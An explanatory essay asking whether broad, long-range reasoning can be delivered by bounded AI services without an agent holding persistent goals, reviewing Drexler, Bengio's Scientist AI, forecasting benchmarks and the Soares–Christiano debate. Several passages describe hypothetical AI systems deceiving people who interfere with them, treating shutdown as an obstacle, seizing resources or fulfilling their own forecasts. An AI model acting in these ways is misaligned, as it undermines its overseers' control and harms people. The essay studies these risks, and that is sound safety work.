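# Can reasoning that integrates many fields be delivered as a bounded AI service?

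## What is a bounded AI service, and why is integrative reasoning its hard case?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how AI could come to do every kind of intellectual work without any single machine that pursues its own aims. K. Eric Drexler described it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of AI systems, each of which performs some kind of task for a client and delivers a result. Some of these systems build new ones, so clients can also bring tasks that no existing system covers.

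He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine smarter than any human could design an even smarter one, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed this idea into a detailed account of the danger. In the version that AI safety researchers mostly discussed, one system improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. Throughout, it behaves as a rational agent, ranking possible states of the world by how well they fit its goal and picking the actions most likely to bring about the best of them. Such a system would be dangerous with almost any far-reaching goal, because staying switched on, gathering resources and becoming more capable would help it achieve nearly all such goals.

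Drexler thought people would probably build a self-improving agent unless somebody prevented it, but he denied that anyone needs one. AI research already consists of loosely connected jobs, such as writing training algorithms, designing chips and assembling benchmarks, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can take over human tasks one after another, it can take over these too, and AI technology then improves ever faster without any system rewriting itself. By the time a self-improving agent became possible, services would already be doing whatever its builders had wanted it for.

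A service is an AI system that performs a specified kind of task for a client and delivers a result. A phone's route planner, for example, takes in a starting point and a destination, searches a map, returns a route and stops. The client is usually a person, but it can be another program. A delivery firm's scheduling software might call the same planner thousands of times a night. Drexler's standard example is translation.

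### What the bounds are

A service is bounded when its developers have limited its task, time, resources and effects. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), summarizing Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler's limits also cover permissible side effects, which matter once a service can take actions as well as answer questions.

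These limits are not equivalent. In the discussion of his critique of the model, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) raised a puzzle with Shah about a service that could do its bounded task better by seizing many more computers. If it would not seize them, it is not acting rationally by the standard of its own objective, but if it would, it is hard to see in what sense its resources are bounded. Shah answered that it would, and that he meant a limit on time. The hope is that nothing a system could seize would help it before its time ran out. That seems a safe assumption for a route planner with a second to work in, but it becomes less safe as the time limit grows to days or months, as harder tasks may require.

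A bounded service can be built on a system with broad abilities. Looking back on *Reframing Superintelligence* after four years, Drexler (2023) admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single large language model, trained on enormous bodies of text, can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Because such a model knows about far more than any one task, the bound on the service has to come from the role people give the model, through its instructions, any further training for the task, and limits on what it can access and for how long. Drexler saw this breadth as favourable to his account of AI services, because "general capabilities can support focused roles".

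### Goals, memory and the single call

A service contrasts with an agent, which here means a system that pursues a goal of its own over a long period and adapts when obstructed. People in AI also use the word more loosely, and Drexler includes "task-focused agents" among his services. If the road to the airport closes, the route planner returns a longer route, or none. An agent trying to get its owner to a meeting abroad would look into trains, phone the airline and, if the flight had left by the next morning, start booking another.

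A persistent goal is an aim that a system carries from task to task without anyone restating it. Persistent state is memory or notes that last from one task to the next, whether or not any goal does. A route planner that stores its user's home address and dislike of motorways has persistent state but no persistent goal.

Human beings have lasting memories, lasting aims and a broad knowledge of the world, and Drexler thinks biology leads us to assume that the three must go together. An organism has to exist continuously, change itself by learning and act in the world to survive, but he marks each of these as optional for an engineered system. He also asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and nobody would doubt their intelligence. Knowledge and skill therefore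 don't require new long-term memories, at least for a problem that can be solved in one sitting. The example does not settle whether they require lasting aims.

A call is one run of an AI model on a given input, ending with an output. Calls are easy to bound because they end, but a bound that holds for every call can fail for a system built out of them. A system that starts a new one-hour call every hour can work for a year, though no call lasts longer than an hour. What kind of system it is depends on what passes between the calls. Suppose each call reads a file of notes, works for an hour and updates the file. If the file holds only findings, such as which suppliers replied and which test failed, the system has persistent state, and whoever starts the next call decides its purpose. If the file also contains the goal "increase our share of the market", and each call chooses the next call's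 task, the goal persists too. The system could then pursue that goal for a year and work around obstacles, while an inspector who looked at the calls one at a time would find only bounded services.

Drexler concedes in general terms that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unitary agent, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warns that services may together develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and leaves the conditions for avoiding it to further study.

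A more specific version of the problem came up in the discussion of Shah's summary. Shah had proposed splitting any long-term project between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he expected the pair to have no dangerous subgoals. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked why a one-hour limit should stop a plan for curing cancer from involving human extinction and the deception of anyone who might interfere. Shah withdrew the claim and said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He still felt that this made them easier to deal with, since people can read and correct a plan, though he admitted that he could not really say why. If he is right, the protection comes from somebody reading the plan. The one-hour limit contributes little, and a developer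 in a hurry could skip the review.

### Three tasks that strain the model

These doubts apply little to a route planner and mainly to integrative reasoning, which is reasoning whose conclusion depends on evidence and trade-offs from several fields at once. Such reasoning seems to need a broad world model, meaning a system's internal knowledge of how things are and what would follow from what. It also tends to have a long horizon, meaning that a task's success is decided over a long time or many steps.

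Strategic planning is the clearest case of integrative reasoning. It involves choosing a course for a state, a firm or an army when the stakes are high, the criteria are unclear and other parties will respond. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over years and decades, but which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. Its advisers have to weigh what the weapons can do, what an adversary believes and what allies will accept, and they may wait decades to learn whether their advice was good.

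Choosing research directions means deciding which questions to pursue next and which to drop. A cancer charity with a fixed budget, for example, may have to choose among more good proposals than it can fund. Drexler notes that allocating money in biomedical research requires judging both the proposals' technical merits and their costs and benefits to people. The right choice also changes as results come in, so this year's decision depends on what last year's projects found.

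Synthesis across fields combines findings from separate disciplines into a judgement that none of them could reach alone. At a firm planning a chemical plant, for example, the chemists know which reaction gives the best yield, the engineers know what heat and pressure the vessels will withstand, the accountants know what the firm can afford, and the sales staff know which impurities customers will accept. Their separate answers are not enough to design the plant, because the vessel the firm can afford may rule out the reaction the chemists prefer. Drexler, who also uses chemical processing as an example, believes that the people who coordinate such work need only a limited share of what each specialist knows. If he is right, combining the fields is a modest, separate task that a service might do. If the trade-offs depend on detailed knowledge of each specialism, combining them may be most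 of the work.

Breadth and length are separate difficulties, and a long-term problem does not by itself require a long-running system. A strategy for twenty years may take an afternoon to draft. Drexler accordingly holds that high intelligence does not push a system towards self-preservation and gathering resources "even if applied to broad problems that are themselves long-term". But a twenty-year strategy also needs redrafting when circumstances change, and something has to connect each draft with the one before. A person with a good memory or a file of notes could do that within the services model, but the work would fall outside the model if the connection were an aim that the system itself keeps.

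Drexler does not claim to know how much of this work can be delivered as a bounded service. In the part of the report on world knowledge, he uses translation to argue that a system can know a great deal and still do one well-bounded job. He expects a wide range of other tasks to follow the same pattern, but says the extent of the range "is an open question". This caveat is easy to miss because most of his headings are flat assertions, including one that superintelligent-level systems "can safely provide design and planning services". He clearly does not limit the pattern to simple jobs, since the tasks for which he thinks broad knowledge is harmless include engineering a city's transport system, which is among the most integrative kinds of engineering. He thinks the same knowledge could bring enormous risks in a corporation that runs itself and maximises profit without constraint.

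### What success would require

Packaging one of these tasks as a bounded service succeeds if four conditions hold together:

1. The client and the developer fix the form of the input and the output in advance.
2. The work ends within a set budget of time, computing and money.
3. The system carries no aim over from this piece of work to the next.
4. The quality of the result rivals that of an agent left running on the same problem.

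A client can fix the form of an answer without defining what makes an answer good. The cancer charity can ask for a ranked list of ten of its hundred proposals, with reasons, without being able to define a good research portfolio. Drexler points out that no developer of translation software ever wrote a formal specification of translation. Fixing the form is harder for strategy, because part of a strategist's job is to discover that the client has asked the wrong question. The budget is the easiest condition to enforce, since a clock is enough. To keep aims from carrying over, somebody has to check the whole arrangement, including the notes and the rule that decides what runs next, as the example of the year of one-hour calls shows.

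A developer who cares enough can design the service to refuse follow-up work, stop at the deadline and leave every decision about what to do next to a person. These three restrictions don't ensure good work. A hurried memo on nuclear strategy can meet all of them and still be poor, while an agent left running can do good work and perhaps meet none of them. Each restriction may also have drawbacks. For example, a deadline may cut off an important line of inquiry, and a system that starts afresh on each task may repeat last month's mistake.

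It makes sense to test CAIS on quality even though it is comprehensive by definition, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the services will be good or easy to obtain. Drexler equates the C in CAIS with the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), and says that anyone who thinks an agent could offer services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as unfeasible. He measures an AI system's practical value by the scope, quality and reliability of its services, and by the time, cost and human effort of getting them. By that measure, a collection of services that could in principle match an agent, but only with ten times the effort, would be less valuable than the agent.

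In a 2019 exchange with Shah, Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine in a way that competes with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly, and he worried that the service coordinating the others would itself need broad understanding and very long episodes. He guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator out of bounded services as well, in which case "the real disagreement is how competitive that decomposition would be". Shah, who was defending much of the model, replied that this was the argument he would make, and later agreed that the crux was whether such tasks decompose. They still disagreed about much else, including how far the evolution of human intelligence is a guide to AI and whether a human chief executive with an AI adviser is really in control.

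Ngo allowed that advanced AI might well be modular. He thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify, or even understand, each module's role and its connections to the others, when training could find better arrangements on its own. Without that requirement, he remarked, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. So a collection of services might match an agent's quality by letting training settle the division of labour, but in doing so lose the legible structure that was supposed to make it safer.

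Shah shared some of this doubt. He concluded from deep learning that a system trained end to end, from raw input to final result, tends to beat one that engineers assemble from designed parts. This had happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

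Drexler had two replies. The first was that organisations already achieve superhuman competence by dividing knowledge and labour among specialists. The second was that an agent able to do everything would have to contain all the same functions, so combining them in one system would hide the complexity without reducing it. In his retrospective, Drexler grants that language models weaken the second reply "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how one system can have very broad abilities, and that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. But if general agents are not especially hard to build, the case for using services on the hardest tasks has to rest on the quality of their work.

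## Does broad knowledge of the world bring goals with it?

Strategy, research planning and synthesis across fields all require a broad model of the world. If acquiring such a model always gave a system aims of its own, bounded services would fail at these tasks before the question of how to divide the work arose. Drexler's argument that a system can have this knowledge without such aims starts with translation.

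### The well-read translator

In English, "the solution was basic" is about acidity in a laboratory report and simplicity in a business memo, and many languages use a different word for each. A translator who handles whatever clients send therefore needs to know some chemistry and business, as well as sport, politics and why people say things indirectly. Developers have a commercial motive to keep adding such knowledge to a translation system, because each addition removes some mistakes. But the system's task is still to translate the text it receives, and knowing more chemistry changes the words it chooses without giving it anything else to do. Drexler concludes that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

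His evidence came from Google's translation systems of the time. Researchers there had trained one network on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than they had used for a single pair, and it did nearly as well as the best single-pair systems. The network encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever the language, and sentences with different meanings very differently. It had apparently come to represent something like meaning in general, while still doing nothing but translating text.

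This question matters because limiting what AI systems know is an obvious way to try to keep them safe. A developer might, for example, build a chemistry system that knows only chemistry. Drexler discussed this approach in 2015 and still thinks it could help, but he expects that good systems will not divide neatly by subject. Training on mathematics helps a system with chemistry textbooks, and a translator of books on the history of chemistry benefits from knowing both chemistry and general history. Separating subjects for safety would therefore lower quality most in tasks that combine fields.

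Drexler treats translation as one of a family of fixed functions, in which a system maps an input to an output and does nothing else. Another function could predict something's likely next state from its present one. Others could predict the probable outcome of a proposed action, or how much people would approve of an outcome. More knowledge improves all of these functions, and better predictions of approval could make other systems safer. A model that had learned from news, fiction, law and history what people object to could check an agent's plans before the agent acted. Drexler notes that the model evaluates only the consequences somebody has predicted, so it could pass a plan whose worst effects nobody foresaw.

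Translation shows that a system can have wide knowledge and still do a bounded task, but it is a favourable case because a translator restates something that already exists. A strategist writes a plan to change what its reader does, so the plan itself can be dangerous, as in Wei Dai's example of the cure for cancer. The translator's knowledge also comes from text written by people, who have aims.

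### Goals learned from people

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, thinks this source of goals matters a great deal. A language model learns by predicting how a human text continues. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that the people who wrote those texts had goals, so a model that imitates them can write as a person with goals would, including goals the prompt never mentions. For example, it may imitate people's lying or their wish to stay alive. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that get good results, further encourages it to steer events. On this view, Drexler is right that knowledge and goals are separate, but the usual training methods give a model both.

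Bengio and his co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI that would have the knowledge without the goals. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A client could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, or how a particular fraudster would probably behave, and the system could predict the fraudster's lies without lying itself. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and hopes to raise intelligence while limiting the other two.

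In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how training should keep knowledge separate from goals. Suppose an article contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. The developers of Scientist AI would first convert it into a record of who wrote those words, where and when. The system would treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence. The developers would handle expressions of desire the same way, so "I don't want to die" would become a fact about a speaker that needs explaining.

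The Scientist AI design also restricts feedback. The system trains on a fixed body of data, and developers may not favour one version over another because of what happened after people used its answers. Without this rule, even training for accurate prediction could cause trouble, since a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can earn more reward by making its own forecasts come true. Scientist AI may predict the effects of its answers, but its training does not reward it for causing them. It also keeps nothing from one query to the next.

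Training might still produce a dangerous system by accident, and the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this. It groups all possible predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise the share in a band. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most $C \times R$. The proof is short, and the bound's usefulness depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small.

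Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require a great many errors in the same direction. Their example is a safety filter on a mental-health chatbot that has 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it assumes independence, which seems unlikely to hold. A predictor with a general tendency to underrate psychological harm could make most of the 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ directly, and that experiments could refute the claim that $R$ is small but could not establish it on their own.

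By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for converting texts into records, but no finished method. In July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. No broad system of this kind exists yet to test the argument that broad knowledge can exist without goals. The argument also covers only the predictor. People could build an agent around the predictor by writing a goal into the surrounding program, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of that arrangement to later work.

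### What a capable agent must know

The Google DeepMind paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem does not show that learning such a model gives a system goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. An agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Goals consist of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ measures how far it may fall short.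 A world model is a set of estimated probabilities for each possible outcome of each action in each state.

The proof recovers this list from the agent's choices. Suppose somebody wants to know how often a certain lever opens a certain door. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. One is to pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most six times, and the other is to pull it ten times and have the door open more than six times. The agent must commit to one of them with its first move. A competent agent picks the likelier way, and by trying other numbers in place of six the questioner can find where its choice switches. If it switches at around seven, the lever works about 70% of the time. An agent that chooses well in all such cases must contain the information in the list, even if no part of it looks like a map. For an outcome with true probability $P$,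 the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent never falls short ($\delta = 0$) on goals of 51 steps, the probability of an even-chance outcome can be inferred from its choices to within 0.1. With goals of 5,001 steps, the margin shrinks to 0.01. For an outcome with a one-in-a-hundred chance, goals of 51 steps give a margin of 0.02, so a very capable agent could treat that outcome as impossible. Richens and colleagues prove that these probabilities cannot be inferred from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results, since such an agent can be optimal without any model of how the world changes.

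They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and grew more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

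The theorem shows that competence implies knowledge, but the converse does not follow. Richens and colleagues explain that the environment, the goal and the policy (the rule that chooses actions) can each be worked out from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, while their method derives a model of the environment from a policy and its goals. A model of the environment alone does not determine a policy, because the goal is missing.

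The agents in the theorem also receive each goal as an input from outside and need not keep it afterwards. A service that carries out multi-step tasks for clients fits the definition as well as an autonomous machine does. The theorem therefore supports Drexler's expectation that capable services will know a great deal about the world, but it has no bearing on whether they will have lasting goals.

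Broad knowledge does add a reason for caution. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal, without further experience. Anyone with a well-informed predictor can therefore turn it into an agent just by adding a goal and a planning procedure. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and studies two ways of using it to improve agents, either keeping it separate from the agent or merging the two. The people who build a system decide whether its knowledge stays separate from the pursuit of goals.

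### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting is closer than translation to the judgement a strategist needs, and forecasts can be scored. Each question is bounded, since the forecaster only has to estimate how likely an event is by a certain date. But one question may concern an election and the next an interest rate or a war, so the work draws on knowledge of almost any subject.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction platforms,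 including Polymarket and Metaculus, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the gap was 0.017, about a year's progress, and the institute projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, ahead of that projection, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give little reason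 to think they differ. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only the questions from data series, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions, but concedes that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually come out ahead by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. Its *Not So Fast* also complains that a database can settle some of the questions that supposedly need judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World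 Cup.

Two other analyses raise further doubts. In *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench score worse than they would have by copying the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beats that price. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that nobody has tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out statistical noise or leakage, where a system finds the answer in material published after the event. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard models without special forecasting software were approaching the average of Metaculus users in May 2026, but were still far from the site's professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human predictions for the autumn, which would allow a fairer comparison.

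Even if the AI systems are only close to the experts, the result counts in favour of services. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves news, discards what is irrelevant or outdated, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before returning a final number. The work on each question ends there, and using broad knowledge does not seem to have required more than this. However, other people chose the questions and made them precise enough to score, which is much of a strategist's job. Accurate forecasts also do not show that the underlying models are free of the tendencies that worry Bengio, since a model with unwanted goals might still forecast well.

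### Holding knowledge and seeking it

The translator and the forecaster rely on knowledge gathered by researchers, reporters and statisticians, whose aims shaped the record because they decided what was worth finding out. A system working at the edge of current knowledge has no such record to rely on. It has to choose which experiment to run, and choosing what is worth finding out seems to require an aim.

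The simulation by Richens and colleagues was too small for this objection to matter. Their agent learned from a record of random actions, so nobody had to decide what to explore. That was enough in an environment with 20 states, but a chemist who mixed compounds at random would learn very little in a lifetime. Richens and colleagues also argue that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent has to learn partly while it works, and can learn no faster than the world responds.

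Drexler answers that people link learning and action because humans learn by acting, but that engineers can separate them. In reinforcement learning, as he describes it, the training algorithm takes no actions, and the trained system learns nothing from the actions it takes. Many copies can gather experience while a central process learns from the pooled record. He argues that rewarding systems for seeking out novel experiences leads to skills and has no natural tendency to produce anything like a person's life goals, though he grants that this kind of open-ended learning about the world carries risks. His answer works well for exploration during training, but less well for a research service, which has to find things out during the job.

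Bengio and colleagues address that case in the 2025 paper, arguing that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In one possible experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. Either result would raise one theory's probability to 90%, removing about half of the uncertainty. In another experiment, a positive result has a 60% chance under both theories, so the outcome would not help decide between them. A predictor can supply all these numbers, and a short program can rank the experiments. Neither step requires a preference about which theory is true.

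In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the same approach to searches, simulations and other tools. Competitive AI systems may have to gather information and adapt as they go, but a person or the program around the predictor can take the actions. They accept tool use when it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and say any component that learns to choose tools should be judged only by whether predictions improve. They warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure towards goals they want to remove, and they leave the design of a full agent with tools for later. Some developers are already taking the opposite approach. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model that trained on experience it had discovered for itself and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark.

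Seeking knowledge requires a goal, but the client can supply that goal with the question, and it can end when the service answers. Much depends on how the client words the request. A service asked which of two theories of a disease is right can stop once the evidence is good enough, but one asked to learn as much as possible about biology has no natural stopping point, and more laboratories, money and time would always help it.

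## Why do critics say that long-range reasoning needs an agent?

Critics of the services model mostly accept that a client can supply the goal and the stopping point for a single question. They doubt that this works for a project lasting months, where much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to do after something unexpected happens. They expect any system that handles such projects well to be an agent, even if its developers call it a service.

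### The advantage of choosing

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work as a tool. A tool, in his sense, calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows a person the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His main example was Google Maps, which has no motive to trick a driver who prefers a different route. Karnofsky thought that programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, and so could choose to build the tool.

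Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents, and that agents will also be more intelligent. He makes the economic argument that customers want the result itself. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are only a substitute. Every step that waits for a person also slows the whole process. If a person's approval took up half the time a trading firm needs for each trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the firm's speed.

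The person may add mistakes as well as delay. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, and later they picked from moves the program suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting human errors, including mouse slips.

This is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every step, but a weaker one against bounded services, because a service can act without approval and still have limits. For example, a trading program can trade without human approval but stop at five o'clock or after losing a fixed sum.

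Branwen thinks agents will be better even at answering questions, because answering well involves many choices, such as which parts of a document to focus on, how long to compute, what to look up, which data to learn from and which experiment to run. Statisticians have long benefited from making similar choices as evidence comes in. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An experiment that shifts its measurements towards whatever proves hardest to estimate can do 50% better, or more, than one that divides them evenly.

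Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Branwen acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

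His essay uses the word "agent" more broadly than this report does. He counts any system that chooses actions, even if the only action is to spend more computing time on a hard question. A system can make nearly all the choices on his list within one bounded task. Cassi's forecasting system makes several of them, and its work on each question still ends with a number. The proof doesn't require the system to keep a goal after it answers.

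One of his own examples suggests that a little freedom may be enough. If each customer joins the shorter of two queues picked at random, the longest waits are much shorter than if each joins a single queue at random. Choosing among three or four queues adds little more. Queues are very different from strategy, so the example proves nothing about it, but it does give a reason to doubt that more agency always brings much more performance.

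Two parts of Branwen's case remain difficult for services. Some useful choices matter beyond a single task, such as which data a system should train on next or how its designers should change it. Drexler would give those choices to other services, but then whatever directs those services faces the same difficulty. Branwen also points out that Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow its advice, and routes that are each best for one driver can slow everybody down. Advice that people reliably follow affects the world much as actions do, and a government that relied on a strategy service would be in the same position as those drivers.

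### Wanting, judged by behaviour

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, argued for a closer link between long tasks and goals. At the time, AI systems were poor at large engineering projects and at writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed few signs of desire. Soares claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact".

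Soares meant desire in a behaviourist sense, judged only by what a system does. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal, without supposing that it felt anything. A chess program already wants checkmate in this thin sense, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

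Long tasks take place in a world that nobody can fully observe and that keeps producing surprises. To succeed reliably, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target, because a system that switched targets after each surprise would rarely reach the original one. Soares therefore considers the link between being able to do long tasks and wanting things almost tautological, though he treats both as matters of degree.

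Two further claims make the link alarming. First, a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans want good food, warmth and admiring friends, as their invention of contraception shows. Soares says he argues even less for this claim than for the link itself. Second, he expects a system that is good at removing obstacles to treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

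If the link holds in a strong form, a service that carries no aim from one piece of work to the next could not match an agent on long projects. But the chess program shows a gap in the argument. It can work out its move from the current position alone, with no memory of the last one, and it makes another move only if somebody gives it the next position. Over a whole game it persistently pursues checkmate, but part of that persistence comes from the person who keeps running it.

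### Plans too large to write down

To avoid a persistent system, someone might ask for the whole plan at the start, as Shah did when he separated the plan maker from the plan executor. Soares had already argued in a comment that for hard projects, such a plan is too big to exist.

Suppose a research team will run ten experiments, one after another, and each can come out in five ways. The results can then form $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ complete histories. A full plan must choose the next experiment in every situation the team might reach. There is one situation at the start, there are five after the first result, 25 after the second, and so on up to $5^9$ before the last experiment:

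$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^9 = \frac{5^{10}-1}{4} = 2{,}441{,}406$$

The team would follow only ten of these 2,441,406 instructions. If it instead consulted a service again after each result, it would need just ten calls.

Written plans can be much shorter than this when many situations call for the same response. If the right response depended only on how many times each outcome had occurred, not on the order, 2,002 instructions would cover every case. Medical guidelines cover thousands of different patients in a few pages for a similar reason.

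Shortening the list does not solve Soares's other difficulty, which is that a surprising result often forces researchers to rethink what they are studying. A planner covering every branch in advance would have to do that rethinking even for results that never occur, and work out the alternative physics that each would imply. The calculation above also assumes that somebody can list the five outcomes beforehand, but a real surprise would not be on the list. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing plans. The instruction to do some science and digest the actual results is short, but only something able to digest them can follow it.

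He concludes that a system asked for a complete plan to solve a hard problem can give only four kinds of answer. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time, and both answers are practically useless. It can return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, and then people have to worry about that reasoner. Or it can ask for each new observation and reply with the next action. People will usually be unable to interpret these actions, and then they have to worry about the system itself.

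*Tools want to become agents*, a blog post that grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, reaches the third of those answers by a different argument. When a client asks a tool for the best plan within the client's money, energy and influence, the tool itself is one of the client's resources. It may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may well be to put the tool in charge.

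### Asking again after each result

Several researchers replied to Soares in the discussion below his post. Paul Christiano, who had led work on language-model safety at OpenAI, did not see why a client couldn't ask for the best next action at each point. Asking many times as events unfold seemed to him little different from asking once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the same suggestion. In the example of the ten experiments, the client would make the ten calls.

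Christiano also questioned whether a system that answers such questions wants anything. Suppose it is good at saying which action would do most to cure a disease. If it is equally good at saying which action would do most to sell umbrellas, it is skilled at working out consequences, but there is little sign that it cares about the disease.

Christiano thought the argument switched between two senses of "want", a step he called "a sleight of hand". In the first sense, a system wants something if it responds to a prompt to get that thing by proposing good strategies and adapting them to obstacles. Language models already did this in 2023, and a client could change what a model wanted by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on the second sense, in which people cannot control what the system wants or discover it by testing. Long tasks may require wanting in the first sense,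 but that does not mean they require it in the second.

Greenblatt described how the first kind of wanting might be enough for long projects. A program that people wrote and understand would track the long-term aim, and a model would do each piece of work, like a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them. To train such a model for a six-month project, people could rate each hour of its work by how promising it looked. Google DeepMind researchers later developed this idea under the name MONA. Greenblatt expected the model to learn to please its raters instead of caring how the project turned out, and he acknowledged that the method might reduce performance.

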